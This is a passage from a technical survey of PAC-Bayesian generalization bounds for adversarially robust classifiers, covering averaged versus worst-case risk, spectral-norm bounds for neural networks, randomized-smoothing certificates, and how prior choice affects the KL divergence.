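On five of the six tasks, both bounds are below one half and so better than guessing. The bounds for coats and shirts are not, although Viallard and colleagues count any value below 1 as informative. Much of the looseness comes from the factor of two. For 4 against 9, the bound on the linear loss is 0.18, which doubles to 0.36, while the vote erred on 11% of the perturbed test images.

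The bounds in the second pair are larger partly because of their square-root form. On unperturbed images of 1s and 7s, both votes had a test error of 0.005, but the first bound was 0.017 and the second was 0.099. With these sample sizes, the square-root term contributes at least 0.066 after doubling, even if the posterior equals the prior.

Rounding the voters' outputs greatly reduced the penalty term. For 1 against 7, with training and attack as in the table, the bound was 1.389 with real-valued voters and 0.143 with rounded ones. Without the penalty, the bound was nearly the same for both, at 0.136 and 0.137. A rounded voter has only two possible losses, so many of its 100 draws tie for worst, which probably makes it much easier to find one draw that is among the worst for most voters.

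Training against an attack also helped. Without any defence, the averaged risk under noisy PGD on 1s and 7s was 0.263 and the bound was 0.577, compared with 0.021 and 0.065 in the table. Under ordinary attacks, the votes did about as well as votes trained with standard adversarial training without considering a bound, so training for a certificate reduced robustness only slightly on these tasks.

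Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the ordinary adversarial risk, because the error under ordinary PGD or IFGSM stayed below them, but their appendix contains exceptions. For 4 against 9 with rounded voters and no defence, the bound on the averaged risk under noisy IFGSM was 0.387, while the vote's test error under ordinary IFGSM was 0.447. With training on random noise alone, the bound was 0.316 and the error was 0.442. For sandals against ankle boots under that same defence, they were 0.273 and 0.326. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise on 2,000 images. They don't refute the theorem, because it bounds the averaged risk, which was 0.157, 0.128 and 0.105 in the three cases.

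Ordinary attacks also give only a lower bound on the robust risk. For undefended votes on 1s and 7s, noisy PGD succeeded more often than ordinary PGD (26.3% against 24.5%), so ordinary PGD missed the worst point in the ball, the noisy version left the ball, or both. The published procedure doesn't project back after adding the noise, so some perturbations may lie slightly outside.

These 2021 results are for tree ensembles on small binary tasks. Much of the later work returned to the worst case, including the certificates of Mustafa and colleagues for convolutional networks, the bound of Xu and Zhang, and the regression certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues, who suggest other generalized linear models as a next step. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks that classify whole graphs into any number of classes.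 Its bounds are for a deterministic network and use a robust margin, which is how far the true class's score exceeds the others under attack.

### The total variation link

To connect the averaged risk to the robust risk, Viallard and colleagues compare two distributions over perturbed examples. Let Δ be the distribution of (x + ε, y) when ε comes from ω. Let Π be the distribution of (x + ε\*, y), where ε\* is a worst perturbation for the vote at that example. Their Proposition 4 states that

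R_r(vote) ≤ R_avg(vote) + TV(Π, Δ).

The total variation distance TV, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The proof uses the set of pairs (x′, y′) that the vote misclassifies. Its probability is the robust risk under Π and the averaged risk under Δ, so the two risks differ by at most the distance between Π and Δ. Viallard and colleagues take this step from a lemma in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020). The lemma holds for any function with values between 0 and 1.

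If the distance were small, a PAC-Bayes bound on the averaged risk would become a certificate against the worst case. Viallard and colleagues don't report the distance in their experiments.

Suppose the data distribution is concentrated on finitely many points and ω has a density, such as uniform noise in the ball. Each example has one chosen worst perturbation, so the points x + ε\* form a finite set F, which has probability 1 under Π. A perturbation drawn from a density hits any particular point with probability 0, so F has probability 0 under Δ. The distance between Π and Δ is therefore 1, and the proposition reduces to R_r ≤ R_avg + 1, which is true of any classifier.

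This happens even when the two risks are equal. Let x be −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, let the label be the sign of x, and let the classifier output the sign of its input. At r = 0.1 no perturbation causes an error, so both risks are zero. The distance is still 1 because it measures whether the perturbed points coincide, regardless of how the classifier labels them.

Digital images are data of this kind. A pixel in MNIST has 256 possible brightness levels, so there are finitely many possible images, though an enormous number of them. The noise that Viallard and colleagues add after each attack has a density, so in their experiments the distance is 1. (Computer arithmetic makes the noise discrete, but the chance of landing exactly on a specified image is still negligible.)

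The problem is hard to see in the paper's formula, which defines the distance as half the average, under Δ, of |Π/Δ − 1|, where Π/Δ is the ratio of the two probabilities at a point. Ohnishi and Honorio likewise define the distance through a density dQ/dP. Such a ratio exists only if Π is absolutely continuous with respect to Δ, which is not the case in the finite example. If one sets the ratio to zero wherever Δ puts its mass, the formula returns ½. The proposition would then be false, because a classifier that errs only at the single point x + ε\* of each ball has robust risk 1 and averaged risk 0, and the difference exceeds ½.

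Letting ε\* be random when several perturbations are equally bad can make the inequality as tight as possible, but finding the distance is then the same problem as finding the robust risk. If an example has no adversarial perturbation, every perturbation is equally bad, so one can draw ε\* from ω itself and the distance is zero. If an example is vulnerable and a random draw succeeds with probability p > 0, one can draw ε\* from ω restricted to the successful perturbations, which is at distance 1 − p from ω. Averaging over examples gives a distance of exactly R_r − R_avg.

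### When the data have a density

The two distributions can overlap if the data are spread out. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, every label is −1, and the classifier errs whenever its input exceeds 1. Adding r to x is always a worst perturbation, so Π is uniform between r and 1 + r. If ε is uniform between −r and r, then Δ has the same density as Π except near the two ends, and the distance between them is r. At r = 0.1, the averaged risk is 0.025, and the proposition bounds the robust risk, which is 0.1, by 0.125.

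It isn't quite enough for the data to have a density, because an attacker may push each vulnerable input just across the decision boundary. This is still a worst perturbation, since the error is either 0 or 1, but it can concentrate probability on a surface that has no volume, to which Δ assigns no probability. In the one-dimensional example, this happens if the attacker pushes every vulnerable input to the same point. The distance therefore depends on which of the worst perturbations the attacker chooses, even though the robust risk does not.

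Giving ω point masses is another way to create overlap. If ω puts probability a on the chosen worst perturbation of every example, the distance is at most 1 − a. But the worst perturbation depends on the final vote, and ω has to be fixed before the posterior is learned.

The distributions discussed so far are over inputs, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over classifiers, P and Q. Overlap in one space implies nothing about overlap in the other. In the 2021 experiments the set of voters is finite, so if every voter has positive prior weight, KL(Q‖P) is at most the logarithm of one over the smallest weight. The bounds on the averaged risk are therefore informative even though the distance between Π and Δ is 1. Conversely, a Gaussian prior over network weights and a posterior that puts all its mass on one network have infinite KL divergence, even if r = 0 and there is no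 attacker.

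## Certificates for neural networks by weight norms and by randomized smoothing

A Gaussian prior can still certify a single network if small random changes to its weights barely change its outputs. The posterior is then the trained weights plus Gaussian noise, which keeps the divergence finite, and a further argument transfers the bound from the noisy networks to the trained one. This works for any feedforward network, but for networks of practical size the bounds are many orders of magnitude above 1. The other method, randomized smoothing, keeps the classifier random and adds noise to its inputs, which makes verifying robustness on the training examples feasible. Mustafa and colleagues used it for their non-vacuous certificates.

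### From noisy weights to one network

Norm-based bounds use margins. A network f_w with weights w gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The margin loss at level γ > 0 counts an example as an error when its margin is at most γ, even if the prediction is correct.

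In 2017 Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues used this loss to obtain a PAC-Bayes bound for a deterministic network. Suppose that with probability at least one half, adding random noise u to the weights changes every score on every input by less than γ/4. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

standard risk of f_w ≤ margin loss of f_w on the sample + 4√( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ),

where KL is the divergence of the distribution of w + u from the prior. The proof discards the noise draws that change some score by more than the limit. This removes at most half of the probability and raises the divergence to at most 2(KL + 1). In each remaining noisy network, every margin is within γ/2 of the corresponding margin of f_w. So wherever f_w errs on a new input, the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2, and wherever the noisy network has such a margin on a training example, f_w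 has a margin of at most γ. Applying PAC-Bayes to the noisy networks at level γ/2 therefore links the two losses of f_w.

It remains to find how much noise the network tolerates. Take a network with L layers, at most H units per layer, ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and inputs of Euclidean length at most B. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A change in one layer passes through all later layers, each of which can stretch it. If the noise U_i in each layer has spectral norm at most ‖W_i‖/L, the output changes by at most

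e · B · ∏‖W_i‖ · Σ ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

To keep this below γ/4, the standard deviation σ of the noise has to shrink as the product of the spectral norms grows. With a prior centred at zero and the same σ, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so it scales with the square of that product. The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but this σ does, so the proof fixes a grid of possible values for σ in advance and takes a union bound over the grid.

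### Bounds for one attack at a time

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) extended this argument to networks under attack. This case is harder because the attack depends on the weights. Adding noise to the weights changes the scores both directly and by changing the perturbation the attacker chooses.

Farnia and colleagues fix the attack algorithm and bound how far its output can move. The fast gradient method, for instance, shifts the input by a distance r in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. If the gradient is very short, a small change in the weights can reverse its direction. They therefore assume that the gradient has length at least κ at every input within r of the data, for every label. The complexity term of the bound then contains the extra factor

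1 + (r/κ) · ∏‖W_i‖ · Σ_i ∏_{j≤i} ‖W_j‖.

With five layers of spectral norm 1, κ = 0.01 and r = 2.44, the radius they use on CIFAR-10, this factor is about 1,200. They prove similar bounds for two other attacks. The projected gradient method repeats the step several times, and its factor contains a geometric series in the number of steps, which can grow without limit if the gradient varies too quickly relative to κ. The third attack, Wasserstein risk minimization, penalizes the squared length of the perturbation instead of imposing a fixed radius.

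The assumption about κ is hard to defend. Farnia and colleagues train with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero as the network becomes confident of the right label, so κ must be small for a good classifier. They plot gradient lengths for training samples after regularization and find them consistent with the assumption, but the theorem requires it to hold at every point near the data. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, because the activation function must be smooth, and each bound covers only one attack algorithm.

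The analysis was more useful as a guide to training. Farnia and colleagues scaled down any layer whose spectral norm exceeded a chosen limit, a technique called spectral normalization, and tested 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. When they trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient method, spectral normalization raised test accuracy under that attack from 54% to 63% and lowered training accuracy from 98% to 93%. The gains in test accuracy were 11 percentage points for projected gradients and 4 for the penalized attack. Without adversarial training, ordinary test accuracy stayed at 79%. These test accuracies were measured directly and don't depend on the theorem.

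### Following the worst margin instead of the attack

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removes the assumption by considering how much the worst margin changes, regardless of where the attacker finds it. Suppose a ball around an input contains two vulnerable points, with margins of 1.00 and 1.01. Weight noise raises the first to 1.02 and lowers the second to 0.99. The attacker's best choice moves from the first point to the second, perhaps across the whole ball, but the worst margin changes only from 1.00 to 0.99.

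The general argument takes a few lines. Let g_w(x) be the difference between the scores of two classes, and let G_w(x) be its smallest value within distance r of x. For any other weights w′, let x\* be the point at which g_w′ is smallest in that ball. Then

G_w(x) ≤ g_w(x\*) = G_w′(x) + ( g_w(x\*) − g_w′(x\*) ).

So G_w exceeds G_w′ by at most the change in the ordinary margin at one fixed point of the ball, and swapping w and w′ bounds G_w′ − G_w in the same way. Points in the ball have length at most B + r, so every step of the earlier proof still holds with B + r in place of B.

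The result of Xiao and colleagues bounds the robust risk of a deterministic ReLU network against every perturbation of length at most r:

robust risk ≤ robust margin loss on the sample + O( √( ( (B + r)² L² H ln(LH) Φ(w) + ln(Lm/δ) ) / (γ² m) ) ),

with Φ(w) = ∏‖W_i‖² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖². At r = 0 it reduces to the 2017 bound for standard risk. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version for ResNets, in which each layer's input is added to its output and ‖W_i‖ + 1 replaces ‖W_i‖ in the formula.

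For attacks not limited by a norm, the bound uses D, the greatest length of any altered input, in place of B + r. An attacker who could replace an input with any other vector of length at most B would thus leave the complexity term unchanged but raise the other term, the robust margin loss on the sample. A valid certificate would also need a verifier to bound that loss.

### Bounds in the thousands and trillions

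Xiao and colleagues evaluated the two complexity terms for VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, and compared them with the measured generalization gaps (the differences between test and training error).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generalization gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound on it (2017) | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust generalization gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
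| Bound on it (Xiao and colleagues) | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

They list the bound of Farnia and colleagues as not available. Since a gap can't exceed 1, all six bounds are vacuous. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice, with or without an attacker.

With the constants from their proof, the argument permits very little noise. For a network with 19 layers of width 512, each with spectral norm 1, inputs of length up to 50 after the attack, and a margin of γ = 10, the proof sets σ to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Even if every weight matrix had the smallest possible Frobenius norm, the divergence would be about 8 × 10¹¹, and with 50,000 examples the bound would be about 16,000. A larger γ would not make the bound useful, because no margin in such a network can exceed about 71, and at γ = 71 the bound is still above 2,000.

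The noise has to be this small because the proof uses the input on which the noise does the most damage, assumes that every layer amplifies the resulting error as much as it can, and requires all margins to hold. Real noise rarely lines up with the most sensitive direction of every layer.

The formula shows how the bound scales. If every spectral norm in a 19-layer network grows by 10% while the margins stay fixed, the complexity term grows about sixfold. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights also rescales its margins, so the relevant quantity is the product of the norms relative to the margin γ. The term falls like 1/√m, so bringing the robust CIFAR-10 bound down to 1 with the same weights and margin would take more than 10²¹ times as many examples.

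Earlier robust bounds contained terms that standard bounds lacked, and these terms might have explained why robust generalization is so poor. Xiao and colleagues prove a robust bound without them, so they attribute the terms to the mathematics of the earlier proofs and suggest that the larger weight norms produced by adversarial training probably contribute to the gap. The table gives this explanation limited support. Both bounds rank the three datasets in the right order. But the robust gap is 8.6 times the standard gap on MNIST and 3.3 times on CIFAR-100, while the robust bound is 2.4 times the standard bound on MNIST and 49 times on CIFAR-100. The ratio between the bounds is therefore smallest on MNIST, where the attack increased the actual gap by the largest factor.

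In 2026, *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* addressed part of the looseness. Earlier robust bounds for graph networks used equal noise in all weight directions, as in the argument above. The new analysis shrinks the noise only in directions that affect the class scores. With K classes, each block of weights has at most K such directions for a given graph, so the leading dimension factor in the bound becomes K instead of a multiple of the hidden width H. Replacing 512 by 10 under a square root reduces the bound by a factor of about seven, which is small compared with the bounds in the table. The attacker may change every node's features by up to a fixed amount and may also rewire the graph. The analysis can allow any rewiring because the normalized matrix that spreads information between nodes never increases a vector's length. The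 paper has no experimental section.

### Verifying robustness with noisy inputs

Mustafa and colleagues avoid the product of spectral norms by keeping the weights random at prediction time. They therefore don't have to prove that noise leaves the scores nearly unchanged, and the noise can be as large as the network tolerates in practice.

Randomized smoothing deals with the maximum over perturbations. Let g be the smoothed classifier, which outputs the network's most frequent class under Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this class has probability at least p > ½, the output of g stays the same at every input within Euclidean distance

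σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the input slightly only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original. The formula holds for any network, however large its spectral norms.

Mustafa and colleagues use σ = 0.5. To certify an image at radius r = 0.5, the network must then pick the right class for at least 84% of noisy copies, and at r = 1 for at least 97.7%. They compute the certificate in these steps:

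1. Draw 300 networks from the posterior Q.
2. For each network and each certifying image, classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the prediction.
3. Classify 10,000 further copies and compute a lower confidence limit for the probability of that class, with an error rate of 0.001.
4. Count an error if the class is wrong or the limit is too low to certify radius r.
5. Average the errors over images and networks, add allowances for the random sampling, and insert the result into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

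The count in step 4 is a verified loss, apart from rare sampling errors, which step 5 covers. Step 3 also limits the radius, because even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the exact binomial lower limit is only about 0.9993, which certifies a distance of about 1.6.

The procedure takes a lot of computation, about 90 billion classifications for 30,000 certifying images. Mustafa and colleagues report that training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The user must also smooth every prediction, and the theorem covers the exact smoothed classifier, which a finite number of noisy copies can only approximate.

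The published theorem appears in two versions that give different certificates. They differ in the step 5 allowance for having drawn only 300 networks, where the appendix correctly divides by the number of networks and the main text divides by the number of images. Suppose the average in step 5 is 0.10, there are 30,000 images and the divergence is 500. The appendix formula raises 0.10 to 0.17 before the PAC-Bayes step and gives a final certificate of about 0.24. The main-text formula gives a final certificate of about 0.17, which is too low to be valid at the stated confidence. According to the paper, the plotted bounds follow the theorem in the main text, so anyone relying on them should check the published code first.

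### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used a network with 13 convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 41 million weights.

The prior and posterior are both Gaussian, with independent noise in each weight. The researchers trained the prior's mean on half of the MNIST training images or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They used the remaining images to learn the posterior and compute the certificate, and the bound stays valid because the prior never used those images. They learned the posterior by minimizing a smooth upper bound on the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate, with cross-entropy in place of the zero-one loss. They generated the attacks with 10 steps of projected gradient descent at a training radius of 1.0. They also multiplied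 the KL term by 0.1 during training, which is known as KL attenuation and has since been analysed by García-Pérez and colleagues. None of these approximations affects validity, because the bound holds for every posterior and the final calculation uses the verified loss and the full KL term.

Mustafa and colleagues present the certified risks as curves over the attack radius, without a table of values. They report non-vacuous bounds on both datasets and find that the bounds barely exceed the share of held-out test images that the same procedure fails to certify. The PAC-Bayes step therefore adds little to the certified risk, most of which comes from images that the smoothed networks misclassify or can't be shown to classify robustly.

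Training against attacks lowered the certified risk without noticeably widening the gap between the bound and the training figure. On CIFAR-10, however, networks trained against stronger attacks had worse bounds for r below 0.2. Reducing the input noise to σ = 0.25 improved the bounds against weak attackers but made them much worse from r = 0.7. This is close to what the formula predicts, since certifying a radius of 0.7 with that noise requires classifying 99.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly, and no image can be certified beyond about 0.8.

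Other experiments show that the certificates depend heavily on the training procedure. Without the KL term in the objective, the training error fell but the bounds became vacuous. Adding smoothing only after ordinary training gave poor certificates. The prior also tended to overfit. In early experiments, its training error was often close to zero while the posterior's stayed at about 50%, until the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On CIFAR-10, the posterior failed to converge when the prior's covariance exceeded 0.015 times the identity matrix.

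Mustafa and colleagues attacked unsmoothed deterministic CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent. The error rate on the training images was higher than the upper bound that the smoothing procedure gave for smoothed networks. Since attacks underestimate the robust error and verifiers overestimate it, the smoothed networks had lower robust error on these images at the radii tested.

They also observe that the gap between the bound and the training figure was nearly the same for the network with 4.8 million weights and the one with 41 million, and conclude that KL divergence measures complexity better than the number of parameters does. The comparison is confounded, because the larger network's prior was trained on a larger share of the data. When the prior is already a nearly trained network, the posterior stays close to it, so the KL divergence is small whatever the network's size.

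### Smoothed votes and worst-class error

Two papers from 2025 combine smoothing with norm-based bounds. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a deterministic vote for problems with two labels. It adds Gaussian noise to both the weights and the input and outputs the most probable label. If the two labels have probabilities p_A > p_B at an input x, the vote's label can't change within the distance

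σ √( −2 ln( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ) ).

A vote of 0.9 to 0.1 gives a radius of about 1.01σ, compared with 1.28σ from Cohen's formula, which also applies here. A vote of 0.6 to 0.4 gives 0.20σ. The theorem bounds the vote's error under perturbations within this radius by its margin loss on unperturbed training examples plus a term that depends on the spectral norms.

That is weaker than a bound on robust risk at a fixed radius. Within the radius for an input x, the vote gives the same label as at x, so it errs somewhere in that ball exactly when it errs at x. The theorem therefore bounds the ordinary error and gives each new input a radius that may be close to zero. A certificate at a fixed r would also require a bound on how often a new input's radius falls below r.

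The theorem makes σ depend on the spectral norms, so the noise, and hence the radius, is very small for a deep network. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead used the largest σ that lowered accuracy by about 2% on MNIST or 5% on other datasets. They then measured certified accuracy on test images, with and without a penalty that discourages correlated outputs and so lowers the spectral norms. The penalty modestly increased the certified radii for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and added between 0.5% and 3.3% to the training time. These are test-set results, without a numerical value for the bound.

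A classifier with a low average error can also have a high error on one class. If it errs on 5% of the inputs in nine equally frequent classes and on 55% in the tenth, its overall error is 10%. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, bound the highest error rate of any class. They use a confusion matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Each other entry, in row i and column j, is the share of class j that the classifier labels as i, so each column sums to the error rate of one class. Their bound is a constant times the largest eigenvalue of this matrix on the training data, plus a norm-based term that depends on the size of the smallest class.

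Here too, the theorem covers errors on unperturbed inputs, and robustness comes from the radius that smoothing certifies for each input. The norm-based term contains the same product of squared spectral norms, so it will be just as large for a deep network. The practical result is a training penalty on the largest eigenvalue. Jin and colleagues report that this penalty significantly improved certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

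### Training objectives that certify nothing

Some methods take only a training objective from PAC-Bayes theory. Zifan Wang and colleagues, in work first released in 2022, minimize an upper bound on a PAC-Bayes bound using the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the weights raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the trace, so a network with a small trace tolerates more noise. In a related method from 2020, Dongxian Wu and colleagues train the network against attacks on its weights as well as its inputs.

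Mustafa and colleagues note that these methods work against attacks in practice but give no guarantee on the population robust risk. They include Viallard and colleagues' work in this group, although its 2021 bounds do certify the averaged risks.

Mustafa and colleagues also train with attacks, a substitute loss and a reduced KL term, but they obtain a certificate by then evaluating a valid bound on the finished posterior. One could do the same for a network trained by Wang's or Wu's method, using a Gaussian posterior centred on its weights. The bound might still be vacuous, because a network can be accurate under attack even if a verifier can't confirm its robustness or its weights are far from the prior.

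## When the prior's support makes the divergence infinite

A single trained network has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the PAC-Bayes-kl bound equals 1 and more data don't help. The divergence is infinite because a point mass on one weight vector is not absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian. Absolute continuity is a stricter condition than lying within the prior's support, which for a Gaussian contains every possible weight vector.

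### Support and absolute continuity

The support of a distribution P is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has positive probability under P. A posterior Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

Let P be a standard Gaussian on the line and Q a point mass at 0. Every interval around 0 has positive probability under P, so 0 is in the support of P. But the set containing only 0 has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite. The same is true for a point mass anywhere else on the line.

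Absolute continuity implies that the support of Q lies inside that of P, because the region outside P's support has probability zero under P. The converse is false, as the point mass shows. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) describes KL bounds as restricted to cases where P's support contains Q's, a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) uses the exact condition, absolute continuity.

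Even absolute continuity doesn't guarantee a finite divergence. Suppose Q is a Cauchy distribution and P is again a standard Gaussian. Both have positive densities everywhere, so absolute continuity holds. But the log of the density ratio grows like w²/2, and the average of w² under Q is infinite because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so the divergence is infinite too. Gaussian posteriors avoid this problem because their average of w² is finite.

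Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes. Changing the coordinates of weight space therefore can't make an infinite divergence finite.

### Four cases

| Posterior Q | Prior P | Is Q's support inside P's? | Is Q absolutely continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
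| One trained network | Gaussian | Yes | No |
| Gaussian, but with some weights exactly zero | Gaussian | Yes | No |
| Gaussian | Uniform on a cube | No | No |
| One network with quantized weights | Positive probability on every quantized network | Yes | Yes |

For a single trained network, any prior with a density gives an infinite divergence. If the weights vary continuously with the data, no other fixed prior helps. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) illustrates this with an algorithm that outputs the mean of m Gaussian observations. A prior can have at most countably many point masses, since for any k, fewer than k points can have probability above 1/k. The mean lands on one of them with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite for almost every sample.

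Frey and colleagues obtain a finite bound for this algorithm by splitting the sample into blocks and conditioning the output on one block at a time. The conditional distribution has a density because the other observations are still random. With blocks of one observation and the output's own distribution as the prior, the divergences total only about half a nat. But the bound holds on average over training samples instead of with probability 1 − δ, and computing it requires some knowledge of the data distribution. They also prove that, in general, a high-probability version with the usual logarithmic dependence on δ can't shrink faster than about 1/ln m, even where the average version shrinks like 1/√m.

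Pruned networks give the second case, because pruning sets many weights exactly to zero. If Q adds Gaussian noise only to the remaining weights, it is random but still gives probability 1 to a subspace with zero volume, and a Gaussian prior gives that subspace probability 0. A single weight that is always exactly zero is enough to make the divergence infinite. Two weights that are always equal are also enough if the prior draws them independently. If the prior gave the subspace probability p > 0, the total divergence would be ln(1/p) plus the divergence within the subspace, by Alquier's calculation for mixtures of models.

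In the third case, the posterior puts some probability outside the prior's support. Let P be uniform over the cube of weight vectors with every entry between −1 and 1, and let Q be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 0.1 in each of a million directions. The probability that any weight leaves the cube is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the divergence is infinite. Restricting Q to the cube and rescaling it to total probability 1 lowers the divergence to about 1.58 nats per weight and changes the risk of the Gibbs classifier by at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. This doesn't work for a single network or a pruned one, because the set to discard has probability 1 under Q.

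Quantized weights take only finitely many values, so a prior can give every network positive probability. If it gives the chosen network probability P(w), the divergence is ln(1/P(w)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows for any single predictor under a discrete prior. In a sense this covers every real network, since computers store weights with limited precision. Suppose a prior draws each weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and rounds it to the nearest 32-bit number. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of 0.1 adds about 17.8 nats to the divergence. A million such weights add 17.8 million nats, which is finite but far too large for a useful bound with 60,000 examples.

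### Infinite and merely too large

With enough data, a finite divergence adds little to the bound, but Alquier gives an example that needs a lot of data. A network with 100 hidden units classifies images of 100 × 100 pixels, and each of its 1,000,100 weights is either −1 or +1. Under a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on a single network has a divergence of 1,000,100 × ln 2, or about 693,000. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the square-root form of the bound is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which doesn't follow from his formula.) With a million examples it is 0.59, still worse than guessing on two balanced labels, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is almost exactly one half.

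An infinite divergence requires a different prior or posterior. If the divergence is finite but too large, it helps to ask how large it would have to be for any posterior under the given prior.

### How much prior mass good classifiers need

Let G be any set of classifiers that one regards as good, such as those with robust risk below 10%. The change-of-measure step in the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for every function φ:

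average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^φ under P ).

Suppose P(G) is positive, and let φ equal ln(1/P(G)) on G and 0 elsewhere. Its average under Q is Q(G) ln(1/P(G)). The average of e^φ under P is P(G) · 1/P(G) + 1 − P(G), which is less than or equal to 2. Therefore

KL(Q‖P) ≥ Q(G) ln(1/P(G)) − ln 2.

If P(G) is zero and Q(G) is positive, the divergence is infinite by definition. So a posterior can concentrate on good classifiers and keep the divergence small only if the prior gives them enough probability.

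The inequality is nearly tight. If Q is the prior conditioned on G, then Q(G) = 1 and the divergence is exactly ln(1/P(G)), which is 0.69 above the lower bound. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives an example from Gaussian process classification, which places a Gaussian prior directly on function values. The posterior is the prior conditioned on all the training labels, so its divergence is the log of one over the prior probability of getting those labels right.

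In the earlier case with 60,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.10, the bound reached one half at a divergence of about 22,100. For the divergence to stay below that value with 90% of the posterior in G, the prior must give G a probability of at least roughly 10^−10,700. Nobody could find a good classifier by sampling from such a prior, but it might still support an informative certificate. Under attack, G shrinks as the radius r grows. It can shrink to a single threshold between two points, and a Gaussian prior gives any single threshold probability zero.

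In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) study the same requirement for a general class of PAC-Bayes bounds. They prove that the best bound any posterior can achieve depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed among classifiers drawn from the prior, so the number of weights matters only through its effect on that distribution.

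The prior's average risk is a poor guide to the bound, as their small example shows. One prior is split evenly between a perfect classifier and one that errs half the time, so its average risk on the sample is 0.25. Another puts all its probability on a classifier with risk 0.10. With 500 examples, the first gives a bound of 0.062 and the second gives 0.155, because under the first prior the posterior can put all its probability on the perfect classifier with a divergence of only ln 2.

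For a certificate of 1.5% error on 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on classifiers with less than 1.65% training error. On MNIST, guessing each label at random would reach that training error with probability below 10^−50,000. A prior that could separate the ten digits but assigned their names at random would put 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ of its mass on such classifiers, which is enough. If it instead separated the images into 20 pure clusters and labelled each cluster at random, the mass would be 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too little.

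These thresholds are for a bound by Catoni that isn't the tightest available, and the researchers acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass. For a 1.5% certificate, Catoni's bound permits a divergence of at most about 24, whereas the PAC-Bayes-kl bound permits about 897 if the posterior makes no training errors. The required mass then falls to about 10⁻³⁹⁰. The prior with 20 clusters would pass easily, while random guessing would still fail.

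### What a Gaussian posterior costs

Let the prior be a Gaussian with centre w₀ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and let the posterior have centre w and standard deviation s. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) · ( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

The first term is the divergence from moving the centre, and the second is the divergence from changing the width. Consider a network with a million weights, a prior width of 0.1, a posterior width of 0.01 and equal centres. The bracket is 0.01 − 1 + 4.605 = 3.615, so each weight adds about 1.81 nats, for a total of 1.81 million. With 60,000 training examples, that is about 30 nats per example. Even if the noisy networks made no training errors, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would be within 10⁻¹³ of 1. With an empirical risk of 0.10, bringing the bound below one half would take about 4.9 million examples.

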